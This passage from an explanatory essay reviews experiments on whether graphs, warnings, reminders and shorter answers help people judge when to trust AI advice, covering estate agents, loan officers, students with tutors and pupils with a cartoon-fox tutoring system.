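The graphs made the agents less overconfident, but the agents still expected to be right about three times as often as they were. Part of the fall in the average error came from handing more apartments to the AI, which was much more accurate than the agents. If the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the extra delegation would have reduced the overall average only to about €290,000. The rest of the improvement suggests that the agents with graphs chose better which apartments to keep. Their predictions did not improve on apartments they had decided to keep before seeing the details, so they had probably not learned to price apartments from the graphs. With errors this large, though, a few expensive apartments could strongly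 influence the averages.

Agents who handed every apartment to the AI would have had an average error of only about €114,000. Those with the graphs still handled almost half of the apartments themselves, so they did not doubt themselves enough.

The second experiment tested discrimination more directly. Von Zahn and colleagues asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers had repaid their loans. An earlier group had made predictions about the same loans, so the researchers knew which ones people usually got right.

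| Loans | Earlier group's accuracy | Confidence without graphs | Confidence with graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell for both kinds of loan, but more for the harder ones, so the difference in confidence between easier and harder loans grew from 2.3 points to 5.2. Confidence therefore matched difficulty better and did not just fall overall, but the improvement is small compared with the 34-point difference in accuracy. The share of correct predictions, including those made by the AI, rose from 63.2 to 66.0 percent.

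The graphs improved people's self-knowledge only when people saw that the AI reasoned differently from them, so the method may not work for novices. An estate agent has views about how much a balcony or an old building matters, and a graph can contradict them. Novices may have no such views, or they may lower their confidence equally in every case because everything on the graphs is new to them. Von Zahn and colleagues also warn that an AI can learn a misleading pattern, and people who see that it disagrees with them may then wrongly lose confidence.

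The participants judged whether they could do a task themselves, not whether the AI's answers were right, and their opinion of the AI's accuracy hardly changed. Someone who already knows she cannot answer a question gains little from learning this again, because she needs to know which of the AI's answers to doubt.

### Warnings and shorter answers for learners

Learners are closer to the novices in the double curse argument. In a 2024 classroom trial reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave a GPT-4 tutor to 199 Canadian students on a database course. The students answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check it. The researchers also showed some students the tutor's full instructions, others a summary of its goals, and the rest an unrelated text.

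The tutor often explained this question badly. On average, students lost a tenth of the available mark when they revised their answers, but their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Confidence rose less among students who had read the tutor's full instructions, though they relied on its bad advice just as much.

The researchers report that the reminders may have reduced overreliance. Of the students who saw them, 42 percent left their answer unchanged, compared with 36 percent of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also couldn't show whether reminders helped students tell good advice from bad, because on a question where the tutor's advice was mostly poor, students who trusted everything less would look just like students who had learned to spot errors.

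In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a fallibility warning in a tutoring system that made no mistakes. The 252 pupils, aged 12 and 13, solved equations with hints from a cartoon fox. Some read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. Others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages.

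Pupils who read that the fox could be wrong responded by asking it for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. Perhaps they wanted to compare one hint with another, or the warning made them less sure of themselves. The warning had no significant effect on their error rate or on the time they took. The trial shows that a warning can change people's behaviour even when the advice is always correct. Because the fox never made a mistake, the trial can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch errors or learn from them.

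In the follow-up to their experiment with the statistics chatbot, Li and colleagues tested redesigned chatbots that made mistakes. One version expressed uncertainty in every reply, and learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers. But uncertainty in every reply doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong, just as the woman's rating of 80 percent for every answer didn't show which of hers were wrong. The effect on learning was mixed, and Li and colleagues suggest that designers need to keep learners engaged even when learners stop using the chatbot.

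The other version gave shorter answers, which made learners better at detecting errors in logic. This result is more promising for novices because a reader can notice that a conclusion does not follow without knowing whether the facts are true, and a faulty step is easier to see in a short answer. Shorter answers seem to have helped learners use an ability they already had, as the monitoring view would predict. They would help less with a wrong fact in an otherwise sensible answer.

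Pay and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants tell right advice from wrong, but the puzzles needed only school arithmetic. Remedies have clearly improved this ability only when people already had most of the relevant knowledge, or when anyone could find the errors by reading carefully. There is much less evidence that they help people who know little about the subject.

### What happens when the prompt is removed

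Some remedies keep working for a while after they stop. Ma and colleagues stopped giving feedback before the main task, and people's confidence stayed better calibrated for the rest of the session. Von Zahn and colleagues showed their graphs only at the start, and the effects lasted through 30 loan decisions. But Ma and colleagues' experiments took about 20 minutes, and the loan experiment took about 47. A person's confidence could easily return to its old level by the following week.

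Reminders and forced pauses, by contrast, act when someone is about to accept an answer. They might build a habit that continues without them, or people might go back to accepting answers as soon as the pause disappears. They may also lose their effect while still in place, since people can easily stop reading a sentence that appears at the end of every reply. To find out whether the habit lasts, researchers would have to retest the same people some weeks later, without the prompt and with both right and wrong answers to judge.

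### Doubt as a reason to ask someone else

A defender of the double curse could accept all of these results. Reflection can only make people use what they already know. A prompt might lead the granddaughter to suspect that a drug is missing from the assistant's list, but she could not name it. On this view, remedies for poor monitoring help experts and careless readers but do little for novices.

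The reply is fair, but it leaves out the option of asking someone else. In the worked example, the warning did harm because users replaced the answers they rejected with poor answers of their own. Suppose they instead take every rejected answer to an expert who is always right.

| Users | Questions for the expert | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 8 | 84 |
| After the warning | 28 | 88 |
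| After better error-spotting | 12 | 88 |

The warning that lowered users' scores by 8 points now raises them by 4, even though users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they reject a right answer, they now ask the expert instead of losing a point. Users who are better at spotting errors can reach the same score with fewer than half as many questions, which matters if the expert is busy or expensive. A general increase in doubt can therefore help a novice who has access to good help, provided that she acts on it by asking.

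People do not reliably do so. Li and colleagues' shorter answers did not lead learners to use other resources more. Nagashima and colleagues' pupils asked for more help, but from the fox. Abdelghani and colleagues' pupils often asked nothing further after a vague answer.

A prompt might work better if it named someone to ask. People can follow "check this answer" only if they know how to check it, but the granddaughter could follow "ask a pharmacist whether any drugs are missing from this list" without knowing any pharmacology. Somebody who knows the subject would have to decide which answers need such a prompt and whom it should name.
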